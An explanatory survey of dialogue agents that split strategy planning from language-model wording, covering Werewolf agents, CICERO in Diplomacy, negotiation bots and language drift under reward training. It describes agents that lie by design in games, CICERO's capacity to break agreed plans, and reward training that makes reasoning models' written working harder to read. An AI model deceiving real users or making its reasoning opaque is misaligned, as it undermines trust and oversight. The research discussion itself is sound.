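# Separating planning from wording in language-model dialogue

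## Deciding what to say and finding the words

A dialogue agent is a program that converses in pursuit of a goal, such as closing a sale or winning a game. Some dialogue agents have a *planner*, which chooses what the next utterance should achieve, and a *speaker*, a language model that puts that choice into words. The design grew out of bargaining programs from 2017 and 2018. Its best-known later examples play games that depend on conversation. CICERO, from 2022, negotiates in the board game Diplomacy and uses planned moves to guide its messages. A 2024 agent for the party game Werewolf has a planner that outlines each speech. Separating the two parts lets engineers improve the strategy without changing the speaker. However, the speaker can produce a message that doesn't match the plan, or one that accurately expresses a plan that should have stayed private.

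In the social deduction game Werewolf, some players hide their role and the others try to identify them through talk. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe a typical situation in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*. Players 3, 6 and 7 are werewolves. Player 8 has claimed to be the Seer, the one player who can check other people's loyalties, and has accused Player 7. The accusation is correct, so Player 8 is probably the real Seer. A strong reply for Player 3, who has to speak now, is to claim to be the Seer as well, vouch for Player 9 and accuse Player 8. The villagers then can't easily tell which Seer is real.

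In a divided agent, the planner makes that choice. The planner may be a search algorithm, a small trained network or another language model. It sends the speaker an *instruction*, here something like "claim to be the Seer, vouch for Player 9, accuse Player 8", and the speaker writes the speech. In other systems, the instruction can be a tactic label, a set of planned moves (called an *intent* in CICERO), or a *dialogue act*, which is a short formal summary such as propose(price=50).

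The planner also needs a record of what everyone else has said, which a *listener* supplies. In the system that Wu and colleagues built, a language model condenses each speech to under 200 words and then fills in a structured record of who claimed which role, who accused whom and who wants to vote for whom. It records Player 8's claim as a claim, without judging whether it is true. From these records and the votes and deaths so far, the planner picks an action and an instruction. The speaker drafts a speech, and a *filter* checks the draft before anyone hears it. In this system, the listener also serves as the filter. It reads the draft as if another player had spoken it, and the program compares the resulting record with the instruction. If the record of Player 3's draft has "villager" where the instruction has "Seer", the speaker tries again. After a set number of failures, the agent uses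 a speech built from fixed rules instead.

### The two games

Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student in Moscow, devised Werewolf in 1986 under the name Mafia. The nine-player version that Wu and colleagues use sets three werewolves against a "good" faction of three ordinary villagers, a Seer, a Witch and a Hunter. Only the werewolves know one another. Each night they choose a player to kill, the Seer learns which faction one player belongs to, and the Witch may use her single antidote to save the victim or her single poison to kill someone. In the morning a moderator announces the deaths but not their causes. The survivors speak in turn, without interruptions, and then vote on whom to exile. If the vote is tied, they speak and vote again. If the werewolves kill the Hunter or the players exile him, he may shoot one player as he leaves. The good faction wins by removing every werewolf,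 and the werewolves win by removing all the ordinary villagers or all three special roles. Roles stay secret even after a player is out, so a werewolf has a role to hide in every speech.

In Diplomacy, players hide their next moves rather than secret roles. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the 2022 paper on CICERO by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes the rules. Seven players, each running a European power, compete for 34 supply centres on a map, and anyone who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who can promise anything but aren't bound by what they promise. Then everyone submits orders simultaneously. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. The better-supported side wins a contested region, and equal support usually means that nobody moves. A player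 therefore makes little progress alone, and has to tell allies enough of the plan to get their help without revealing enough for a victim to prepare.

### How the components learn

A *language model* is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train such a model on a very large body of general text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower collection. Bakhtin and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model with 2.7 billion parameters on messages from 40,408 human games of Diplomacy.

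*Imitation learning* trains a program to do what people did in the same situation, by raising the probability it gives to the recorded human choice. It rarely produces a player much better than the people in the recordings. In *reinforcement learning*, the program acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the choices that led to higher reward more likely. Wu and colleagues, for example, give a werewolf +4 for a win and −4 for a loss. In *self-play*, the program plays against copies of itself, so it can practise over far more games than people would ever play with it.

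Self-play works well in purely competitive two-player games, where certain algorithms converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee doesn't extend to games that need cooperation, where copies of an agent can settle on habits that no human partner shares. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier agents that did well at their task while their language became uninterpretable. This risk is a large part of the reason for using a separate planner, which lets reward shape the moves while the speaker keeps learning its language from people.

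### Measuring control

*Controllability* is how reliably the speech follows the instruction and avoids contradicting it. The direct way to measure it is to have people who know the game judge the messages. For CICERO, two expert players read messages written for 126 Diplomacy situations and marked whether each one fitted the board, whether it fitted the agent's plan, and whether it was notably good by the standard of an average human player. They compared unfiltered messages from three speakers.

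| What the speaker received | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably good | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, game state and planned moves | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

The planned moves clearly helped. The experts co-wrote the paper and chose the situations because they were interesting, but they did not know which speaker had written which message. In the top row, a speaker that never saw the plan still agreed with it three times in four, probably because many messages did not touch on the plan. Counting contradictions favors speakers that say little, since a reply like "ok" contradicts nothing.

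Checking sentences with a parser costs less than using a panel of experts. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), a comparison of programs that turn structured facts into sentences, used pattern matching to compute a slot error rate, the share of required facts that the sentence gets wrong. Missing facts were the most common fault, while added facts were rarer but still serious. The Werewolf filter applies much the same idea to each draft, but like any parser, it can only check what its categories cover. When Wu and colleagues sorted the contents of their human players' speeches, about a fifth ended up as irrelevant or unprocessed.

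### Measuring fluency

*Fluency* is how natural, coherent and fitting the speech seems to readers or listeners. Human judges usually rate it. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), native speakers use a typical scale, from 1 (largely unintelligible) to 5 (reads like the work of a proficient native speaker).

Researchers have not agreed on what "fluency" means. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a review of 165 papers in which the term covered 15 different criteria. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reports that judges in machine translation almost never received a definition. Fluency scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

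The question also matters somewhat less now, because current models seldom write broken sentences. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that dialogue researchers now rate fluency much less often. They also found that 46% of papers in 2025 used language models as judges, while 43% used people. The automatic judges agree only weakly with human judges on fluency and coherence, with median correlations of about 0.4 or lower.

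The "fitting" part of the definition matters most for game agents. Wu and colleagues had ten experienced Werewolf players rank speeches that different systems had written for the same point in a game. The players had to look first for obvious errors of logic or rules, then for reasonable strategy, and last at style. One of the listed errors is saying "I am a Werewolf," so a system can rank higher by admitting this less often, even if its wording doesn't improve.

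### Why perplexity is not enough

*Perplexity* needs no judges. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* words, where P is the probability that the model gave to each word just before seeing it,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(word | the words before it) )

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains perplexity as the geometric average of the number of real choices the model has at each word. A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Perplexity is 1 if the model predicts every word with certainty, and infinite if it gives a probability of zero to any word that occurs.

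Researchers use perplexity both to test a model on human text, as in the CICERO figures in the table, and to score text that a program has written. Lower is generally better in the first use but often worse in the second. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had the language model GPT-2 continue passages from the web. Human text scored a perplexity of 12.38. When the program always took the most likely next word, its text scored 1.50, and 74% of the passages ended in a repeating loop. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, so the text became more predictable as it got worse. When the program drew words at random from the model's full range of probabilities, its text scored 22.73 and contained a good deal of nonsense. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that good text should score close to the human figure, and suggested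 that human text doesn't score lower because people avoid stating the obvious.

Perplexity is poorly suited to short messages. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that short texts tend to score worse than long ones regardless of quality, and that punctuation alone can change the score considerably.

Perplexity is an average, so testing a model on the correct text can hide a single decisive mistake. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a strong version of this for a broad class of language models, using the task of copying strings of bits. Suppose a model copies longer and longer rows of zeros with complete confidence. If the last zero is changed to a one, the model will still write a zero once the row is long enough. The penalty for that error is at most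 a fixed amount *c*, which adds only *c/n* to the average over *n* symbols, so the average surprise still approaches zero. The theorem concerns very long strings rather than three-line speeches, but the errors that ruin a Werewolf speech are also small, such as a wrong player number or a missing "not".

Perplexity can change little even when messages improve substantially. In the CICERO table, it falls by 4% from the top row to the bottom, while the number of notably good messages rises from 26 to 47 out of 126.

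### Where leaks come from

A *leak* is an utterance that gives other players information the agent had reason to hide. *Self-incrimination* is a leak in which the agent exposes its own hidden role or guilt. A Seer who announces her role to rally the villagers has not leaked it, because she meant to tell them. To find where a leak came from, one has to compare the utterance with the instruction that prompted it.

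Sometimes the plan itself contains information that the speaker should hide. Wu and colleagues print a game log in which Player 9, a werewolf, must speak on the third day. The instruction lists Players 8 and 9 as werewolves and proposes a vote against Player 6. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, turns this into a speech in which Player 9 begins by announcing that he is a werewolf. A filter that compares drafts with instructions would have let the confession through, because it matched the instruction. The log contains mistakes (it lists four werewolves in a game that should have three), so it is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens. CICERO's design carried a similar risk. It based its messages on the moves it meant to play, which kept it largely honest but could reveal to a neighbour which territory it was about to attack.

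The speaker can also depart from a sound plan. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model, speak for werewolves, it had trouble following advice not to incriminate itself. In five games that an early version of CICERO played against people, annotators found that 20 of 1,013 messages did not match the planned moves. The finished agent sent about 130 messages a game, so at the same rate two or three messages per game would not match. A filter can catch these errors by checking each message against the instruction.

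The hardest leaks to catch come from details that the plan left open. Player 3's instruction is to accuse Player 8 and gives no reason, so the speaker has to supply one. The true reason is that Player 8 has exposed a fellow werewolf. Player 3 should not mention this, but a speaker that knows Player 3's role may be able to work it out. Most additions are false but don't leak anything. In the speech from the game log, GPT-4 also declared that Player 7 had been the Hunter, which was wrong and was not in the instruction. CICERO's speaker invented remarks about its personal life and earlier games until its designers blocked about a hundred words and phrases typical of such remarks, including "timezone". The Werewolf filter deliberately allows some latitude on matters the instruction does not mention. A stricter filter would stop more inventions but would probably make the speeches less detailed.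 In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, the programs that added less also tended to leave more out.

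## Bargaining agents, 2017–2018: rewarding words and rewarding moves

Dialogue systems had separate parts for planning and wording long before language models could hold a conversation. In a restaurant-booking program, for example, a parser turned the customer's sentence into a few labelled values, a dialogue manager picked the next step and a text generator worded it. These parts were expensive to build. Wen, Vandyke and colleagues pointed out in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (2016) that engineers had to write each part by hand or pay for labelled conversations to train it, and that a new task needed new data.

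A neural network trained *end to end* learns to go straight from the conversation so far to the next message, with no hand-labelled steps in between. Early networks of this type could chat but couldn't look anything up in a database. Wen and colleagues built a compromise, a restaurant finder for Cambridge that learned from about 680 typed dialogues. It replaced hand-written dialogue acts with a learned list of numbers, but it still needed labels to track the food, price and area the customer wanted.

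### Deal or No Deal

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) did without the labels. In its game, two players divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the objects, totalling 10 points, and some objects are worth something to both players, so they can't both get everything they want. After talking, each player separately enters the division they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, or if the players give up, both score zero. Pairs of crowdworkers played the game, producing 5,808 dialogues.

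The researchers first trained a small network to imitate these dialogues word by word. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, averaging 4.7 points in games against people, who averaged 5.8. They then trained it by reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of itself, rewarding good deals. After every four reinforcement updates, they made one imitation update on the human dialogues.

The researchers used the fixed partner and the imitation updates to keep the agents' language close to human English. When they let both agents learn, the language diverged from human language. Facebook, their employer, said the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) reprinted a sample in which one bot wrote "i can i i everything else" and the other replied that balls "have zero to me to me to me", repeating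 "to me" several more times. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that they had not rewarded the agents for speaking as a normal person would.

With both precautions, the damage was much milder. The network's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, and Lewis and colleagues noted that some of this might reflect different choices about what to say rather than worse English. The harm to bargaining was clearer. The trained agent tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, a tactic that beat its practice partner by 7.1 points to 4.2 but worked badly on people. The share of dialogues with people that ended in agreement fell from 76.5% to 67.3%, and the agent's average score fell to 4.3, below that of the version trained only to imitate.

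Looking ahead worked better than reward training. In this version, the imitation network drafted ten candidate messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the one with the best average result. It scored 5.2, while people scored 5.4. Agents that combined lookahead with reward training tended, oddly, to open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suspected that the network had learned from the human dialogues that people rarely keep haggling after a message that starts this way.

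### How a reward for the deal changes the English

The training rule explains why the English was at risk. Once a dialogue ends, the program gives each word that the agent produced a credit of

R = γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

Here *r* is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, *T* is the length of the dialogue and *t* is the position of the word. The discount γ, set at 0.95, gives later words more credit. The update raises the probability of each word in its context if the word's credit is positive and lowers it if the credit is negative.

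Suppose the agent writes "i need hat hat and book", the partner accepts, and the agent scores 8 points against an average of 5.5. The last word of the dialogue gets a credit of 2.5, and a word ten places earlier gets about 1.5. Every word the agent wrote becomes more probable, including the second "hat". A grammatical sentence in the same place would have received the same credit, so the reward does not favor grammatical wording. If a dialogue scores below average, even its well-formed sentences become less probable.

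The process also reinforces itself. A phrase used in a winning negotiation becomes more probable, so the agent uses it more often and collects more reward for it, while other phrasings become rarer. With only three types of object to divide, the agent needs only a handful of phrases to win. A fixed partner limits the drift somewhat, because it has to interpret each message using what it learned from human English. If the partner is learning too, it can adapt to the garbled phrase, and the two agents no longer need English to bargain.

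Researchers call this *language drift*. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that slowly lose both the grammar and the meanings of a language while they focus on a task. Drift is hard to measure in bargaining, where no message is the single correct one, so Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used translation instead in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One agent translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. The first agent also tended to repeat the same word, since the reward did not discourage it.

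When Lee and colleagues also rewarded the first agent for fluency, meaning English to which a separate language model assigned high probability, its English score recovered to between 21.63 and 25.05, and the German improved further. But a fluent message can still have the wrong meaning, as in their example of an agent that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" and produces a sentence about democracy. Adding a reward for matching a picture of the scene brought the English a little closer to the human translations. They also tried freezing the first agent and training only the second, which preserved the English and brought the German score to 22.37, about two points below that of the pair whose English had drifted.

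### Coarse dialogue acts

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) returned to the three-part design but made the labels deliberately crude. Their *coarse dialogue acts* record only the type of move and its price, if it has one. The researchers tested the idea on the item-splitting game and on a richer task of their own, in which crowdworkers bargained over real items advertised on Craigslist, a classified-ads site. Buyer and seller both saw the listing price, and the buyer also got a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. The workers produced 6,682 dialogues.

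One pair bargained over a ten-year-old television listed at $275, with a buyer's target of $192. After some questions about its condition, the buyer said $275 was a little high and suggested $150. The seller offered $245, with free delivery if the buyer lived nearby. The buyer asked for $225 including delivery, and the seller agreed. In coarse dialogue acts, the haggling becomes propose(150), counter(245), counter(225), agree.

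An agent in the seller's place would produce the $245 reply in three steps:

1. The parser, a short list of hand-written rules, looks for prices and keywords in the buyer's message. It labels the first price offer "propose" and any new price after that "counter".
2. The manager, a neural network, reads the sequence of acts so far and predicts the next one. It doesn't see the sentences. It works with rescaled prices, so that for a seller 1 is the listing price and 0 is 70% of it. On this scale, $245 is about 0.64.
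3. The generator searches the human dialogues for replies in which a "counter" followed a "propose". It ranks them by how closely the message before each one resembles what the buyer has just said, picks one of the best matches with the help of a simple language model, and puts the new price into a template such as "How about [price]?"

The speaker therefore reuses sentences that people wrote rather than composing its own. It needs the conversation as input because the acts leave so much out. The act "inform", for instance, means that it should answer a question but doesn't include the answer. The acts also omit the free delivery, which the two people treated as part of the price, so a manager given only counter(245) couldn't take it into account.

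He and colleagues first trained the manager to imitate the human sequences of acts. They then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning, using the update

θ ← θ + η × Σ (r − b) × ∇ log p(aᵢ | earlier acts, scenario)

where θ stands for the manager's parameters, η is the size of the step, *r* is the reward for the whole dialogue, *b* is the average reward so far and each *aᵢ* is a piece of an act, such as "counter" or a price. (The paper prints a minus sign after θ, but that would make successful acts rarer.) This is essentially the rule that Lewis and colleagues applied to words. The Craigslist dialogues contain nearly 14,000 different words, whereas the manager chooses among fewer than ten types of act and a limited set of prices. The update also leaves the generator alone, so the reward can make counter-offers more common without changing the stock of sentences that express them.

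They tried three rewards, and a dialogue that ended without a deal earned −1 under each of them.

- **Utility** is 1 for a buyer who pays the target price, 1 for a seller who gets the listing price, and 0 for both at the midpoint. For the television the midpoint is $233.50, so the $225 deal gives the buyer about +0.205 and the seller −0.205.
- **Fairness** penalizes the gap between the two utilities, here about −0.41.
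- **Length** is the number of utterances, which encourages the agent to keep talking.

### How the agents did with people

He and colleagues then had crowdworkers bargain with each agent, or with another worker, and rate from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown reasonable human behavior. These are the results for the Craigslist task. "Words" marks agents that a single network ran from start to finish, and "acts" marks the three-part agents.

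| Partner | Human-likeness | Utility | Fairness | Deals reached | Utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | −0.07 | −0.14 | 91% | 10.2 |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | −0.32 | −0.64 | 75% | 7.8 |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 0.06 | −0.12 | 84% | 14.0 |
| Imitation, acts, with hand-written rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | −0.46 | 75% | 11.4 |
| Utility reward, words | 1.7 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 31% | 2.5 |
| Utility reward, acts | 2.8 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 22% | 6.7 |
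| Fairness reward, words | 1.8 | −0.62 | −1.24 | 75% | 9.4 |
| Fairness reward, acts | 3.0 | −0.28 | −0.56 | 68% | 7.1 |
| Length reward, words | 1.9 | −0.79 | −1.58 | 85% | 13.8 |
| Length reward, acts | 3.0 | 0.89 | −1.78 | 40% | 11.8 |

Reward training on words badly degraded the agents' dialogue. The three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of the utility agent's output and 100% of the fairness and length agents' output. The utility agent nearly always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. The length agent, as the buyer of a fitness tracker, told the seller twice that "it's in good condition condition".

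The agents trained on acts stayed much more readable, but only partly because the reward was applied to acts instead of words. They also reused sentences written by people, which could hardly become ungrammatical, while the word-level agents had to write their own. The imitation agents give some idea of how much this matters, since they differed in the same way but had no reward training. Their scores of 3.3 and 3.0 were not significantly different statistically. Adding the utility reward lowered the word-level agent's score by 1.3 points and the act-level agent's by 0.5. The word-level agents also had less protection against becoming unreadable than the 2017 agents, at least on the item-splitting game, because He and colleagues left out the imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues had mixed in.

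The paper is inconsistent about which of the two imitation agents behaved more like people. According to its text, the word-level agent was closer on length and utility, but according to the caption of its results table, the act-level agent was closer on every measure. In the table itself, the act-level agent was closer on utility, fairness and the share of deals reached, and the word-level agent was closer on length.

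Separating planning from wording kept reward training from damaging the agent's language, but the agent still learned to bargain badly with people. The act-level utility agent got its full target price whenever it made a deal, but it made a deal in only 22% of chats. Counting failures as −1, as in training, its average reward with people comes to about −0.56, compared with about −0.11 for the same agent before reward training. He et al. traced the problem to the practice partner, a fixed imitation agent that often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people got annoyed and left.

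The gains from the other two rewards didn't carry over to chats with people either. He and colleagues concluded that the act-level agents optimized their rewards while staying reasonably human-like, but in the Craigslist results this holds only for utility, and only in chats that ended in a deal. The agent trained for fairness reached less fair deals than the one that only imitated (−0.56 against −0.12), and the agent trained for length had shorter conversations (11.8 utterances against 14.0). The length agent had learned sensible ways to keep a chat going, such as asking more questions and waiting for the other side to make the formal offer. But in one chat it offered $36 for the $60 tracker, politely repeated the figure after each refusal, and then made a formal offer of $36, which the seller rejected.

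A version with a few hand-written rules did better. A simple statistical model chose the type of act, and the rules set the price. The agent met the other side halfway when it made a counter-offer and rejected any offer below its limit. It reached a deal in 75% of chats with an above-average utility of 0.23, and its human-likeness score of 3.6 was the highest of any agent. Such rules are easy to add when the planner's decisions are readable labels, and much harder to add when the decisions are hidden inside a network that generates words directly.

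### Plans without hand-written labels

In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) had a network learn its own codes for messages in the item-splitting game. During training, it assigned each message one of 50 codes, chosen to predict the next message and the eventual deal rather than the words of the message itself. Different ways of proposing the same split therefore tended to share a code. One network then learned to choose a code, and another learned to turn the code into a sentence. Reinforcement learning changed only the network that chose the code.

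This is a cleaner test than the Craigslist one, because both the divided agent and the word-level agent generated their own sentences. Only 1% of the divided agent's dialogues contained a repeated message, compared with 12% for an agent in which reward training, mixed with imitation updates, had changed every part. In 1,415 dialogues with people, however, the difference in language was small. People's ratings of the divided agent's language fell from 3.68 out of 5 before reward training to 3.60 after it, and their ratings of the word-level agent's fell from 3.56 to 3.52. By this measure, reward training harmed the divided agent's language at least as much. The divided agent's advantage in points was also modest, 6.26 against 6.01.

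Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, also found that rewarding learned codes worked better than rewarding words, both in this game and in a broader set of service dialogues. But nobody can read the codes, so an engineer can't easily tell such an agent to split the difference. Later planners for price bargaining and persuasion are meant in large part to provide that kind of control.

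### Drift in later language models

Larger language models later improved at the item-splitting game without a separate planner. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had models play against themselves, then fine-tuned them to imitate a filtered selection of the resulting dialogues. In games with people, the trained models scored 2.5 to 6 times as much as the untrained ones.

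Rewarding only the result can still distort the language, as recent work on reasoning models shows. These models write out their working before they answer, and developers often reward them only for a correct answer. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved that such a reward sets no limit on how far the text can move from human language, while imitating a fixed set of examples does. They also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the working, so a model that becomes more certain of the right answer can count as drifting. The theorem doesn't show how much performance a model would lose by keeping its working readable.

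Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, once with rewards and once by imitation. Other models then tried to guess each final answer from part of the working. Reward training made Llama's and Gemma's working harder to follow but made almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems. About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop once it had given an answer. Sullivan and Koller concluded that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behavior to earn the reward, not when it only needs to use abilities it already has.

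## CICERO, 2022: planned moves that steer messages

The Meta team that built CICERO used reinforcement learning for the planner and trained the speaker purely by imitation. The planner's instruction to the speaker is much more precise than a dialogue act such as counter(245), because it lists orders for particular units on the map, both for CICERO and for the player it is writing to.

Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the post that announced the agent, describes a loop of four steps:

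1. From the board and its conversations, CICERO predicts what every player will do this turn.
2. It refines these predictions by planning, then forms an intent for itself and its partner.
3. The speaker drafts several messages that express the intent.
4. Filters reject drafts that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would weaken CICERO's position.

CICERO repeats the loop whenever it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it plays the moves in its latest intent.

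### Predicting what people will do

The initial predictions come from a language model that Bakhtin and colleagues trained on human games. Given the board, the recent orders and one player's conversations, it generates the orders that each player will probably submit. CICERO uses this model to interpret messages, but the model keeps no record of who promised what. A message affects the planner only by changing the probabilities of moves.

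A model that only imitates human players is easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the agent playing England. The model assigned a probability of about 94% to England shipping an army to Norway. Russia, who wanted the army to go elsewhere, then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now put 85% on Belgium. In human games, players seldom send such thanks without an agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of the move.

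### Planning that stays close to human play

The planner corrects these predictions by taking into account what each player stands to gain. Its algorithm, piKL, works with *policies*. A policy gives a probability to every set of orders that a player might submit. The planner assumes that each player wants the policy π with the highest value of

U = u − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

Here *u* is the player's expected final score, given what the others are likely to do, and τ is the imitation model's prediction for that player, called the anchor. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a)), which measures how far π departs from τ. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as π puts more probability on moves that τ makes improbable. The number λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. When λ is large, the planner predicts that players will do roughly what people usually do after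 such a conversation, and when it is small, that they will do whatever scores best.

For fixed expectations about everyone else, the best policy has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score from the orders *a*. Suppose England has promised to withdraw, and the imitation model gives a 90% chance that it will and a 10% chance that it will attack instead. Suppose also that attacking would raise England's expected share of the final score by 0.05. With λ at 0.3, the chance of an attack comes to 12%, barely above the imitation model's figure. At 0.02 it is 58%, and at 0.001 an attack is practically certain. CICERO has no separate lie detector. It discounts a promise to the extent that the other player would gain by breaking it.

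Each player's best policy depends on the others', so the planner recalculates the policies repeatedly and averages the results. It runs 256 rounds for each pair of players that includes CICERO. It starts with six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3, adjusts them for how uncertain the position is, and draws one at random in each round. The plan therefore accounts for a mixture of people who stick to habit and people who calculate. The planner treats each pair separately because conversations are private. For example, if CICERO is playing Italy and has discussed a move to Venice with Austria, the planner should not let France react to that conversation.

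The expected scores come from another network, which was trained by self-play. This network never receives messages as input, because simulating conversations during self-play would have taken too much computation. A similar penalty kept its self-play games close to human play. In simulated games against six agents that only imitated people, CICERO averaged 32.0% of the score. It averaged 25.8% when the self-play network was replaced with one trained only on human games.

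CICERO chooses its own orders by maximizing u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a). The anchor τ reflects what CICERO has said to other players, so the second term weakly rewards orders consistent with those messages. If the conversation makes certain orders ten times less probable, they need only an extra 0.007 in expected score to be chosen anyway, while the average player scores 0.143. CICERO can therefore abandon an agreed plan for a slightly better one, which is relevant to the claim in *AI Deception* (2023) that it broke promises.

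Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the planner with a game in which CICERO, playing France, offered England a truce. In one version, England accepted on condition that France pull back its fleet. CICERO predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and it planned to withdraw too. In a second version, England refused, and CICERO predicted about a 90% chance that England would attack and planned to attack first. In a third, England accepted but also asked France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO planned to pull back the fleet but keep the armies in place, because moving them would have left it too exposed.

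### From a plan to an intent

CICERO's half of the intent is the set of orders it means to play. For the recipient's half, the planner considers orders that the recipient might plausibly submit and that a human player might plausibly bring up at this point in the conversation, where "plausibly" means at least a tenth as probable as the most likely option. It then picks the orders that help CICERO most, so the proposals lean towards CICERO's interests without becoming absurd. The intent also roughly covers the next turn or so, but an imitation model fills in that part because the future position is too uncertain for careful planning to be worthwhile.

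Changing the intent changes the message even if the board stays the same. In one opening position with CICERO playing England, the intent was for England to land in Belgium with French help, and the speaker wrote a message asking France to support the landing. When the intent was instead for England to help France take Belgium, the speaker wrote a message offering that support.

### Labelling 13 million messages

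Training the dialogue model to base messages on intents required human messages labeled with their writers' intents. The archive contained nearly 13 million messages and the orders that players eventually submitted, but it did not record what each player intended when writing a message.

Labeling a message with the orders that the two players went on to submit gives the wrong intent when a player promises support and then attacks, because a friendly message gets a hostile label. It also gives the wrong intent when later messages change the plan. A speaker trained on many such mismatches would learn to rely less on the intent when writing messages, and the planner would lose control of it.

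Bakhtin and colleagues instead defined a message's intent as the orders that both players would most likely submit if nobody wrote anything more. They trained a second prediction model to estimate these orders, and took several steps to tie its estimates to the message:

- **They removed likely lies from its training data.** For each turn, they calculated how probable it was that a player would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest the "truthful" subset.
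- **They hid the rest of the conversation.** The model saw messages only up to the one it was labelling, so later changes of plan could not affect the label.
- **They inserted an agreement.** After the message, they added a line from each player: "I've entered those orders." If the message asked Germany to move from Munich to Burgundy, the model then predicted that Germany would do so, not that it might refuse.

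The team checked the labels against 194 hand-labelled messages. A plain prediction model included the right orders 77% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversation raised this to 87%, inserting the agreement raised it to 93%, and using only the truthful subset raised it to 97%. The 77% baseline was also a prediction model, so the test doesn't show how badly the orders players submitted would have done as labels.

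The method made the speaker quite literal. If a human player lied about a move, the label usually matched the lie rather than the attack that followed. The training data therefore contained few examples of hostile intent behind a reassuring message. It also contained few examples of players honestly announcing an attack, since people rarely do that.

### Better control and better messages

When CICERO was given the intent as well as the conversation and game state, experts judged that 12 more of its messages fitted the plan and 10 more were notably good. With only 126 situations, the gain in quality could be chance, though the gain in messages fitting the plan is less likely to be.

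Control and quality probably improved together because a good Diplomacy message depends so much on the move it proposes. The dialogue model was given the planned moves, so it didn't have to work out which orders were legal or sensible and could use its limited ability on the wording.

The designers considered richer intents that would also have set a message's tone, restricted it to certain moves or covered the moves of third parties. They decided against them because richer intents are harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to give the speaker a combination absent from its training data, which makes its writing unreliable. The simpler intents left much outside the planner's control, and Bakhtin and colleagues list asking questions, explaining moves and revealing information strategically as examples.

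CICERO's intents directly control talk about moves but leave rapport and reasoning to the speaker. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) had a language model label eight tactics, including these three, in human games. Talk about moves had the strongest correlation with gaining supply centres (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20), then reasoning and sharing information about other players (both about 0.18). The correlations are weak, and players who write more use more of every tactic, so these figures don't show that rapport wins territory.

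The objection to richer intents also partly reflects the limits of language models in 2022. CICERO's speaker could learn what an instruction meant only from labelled examples. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) shows that by August 2025 general-purpose chat models could play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. Wu and colleagues later tested a CICERO-like design in Werewolf, where planned moves cover much less of what players need to say.

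### Filtering out mistakes

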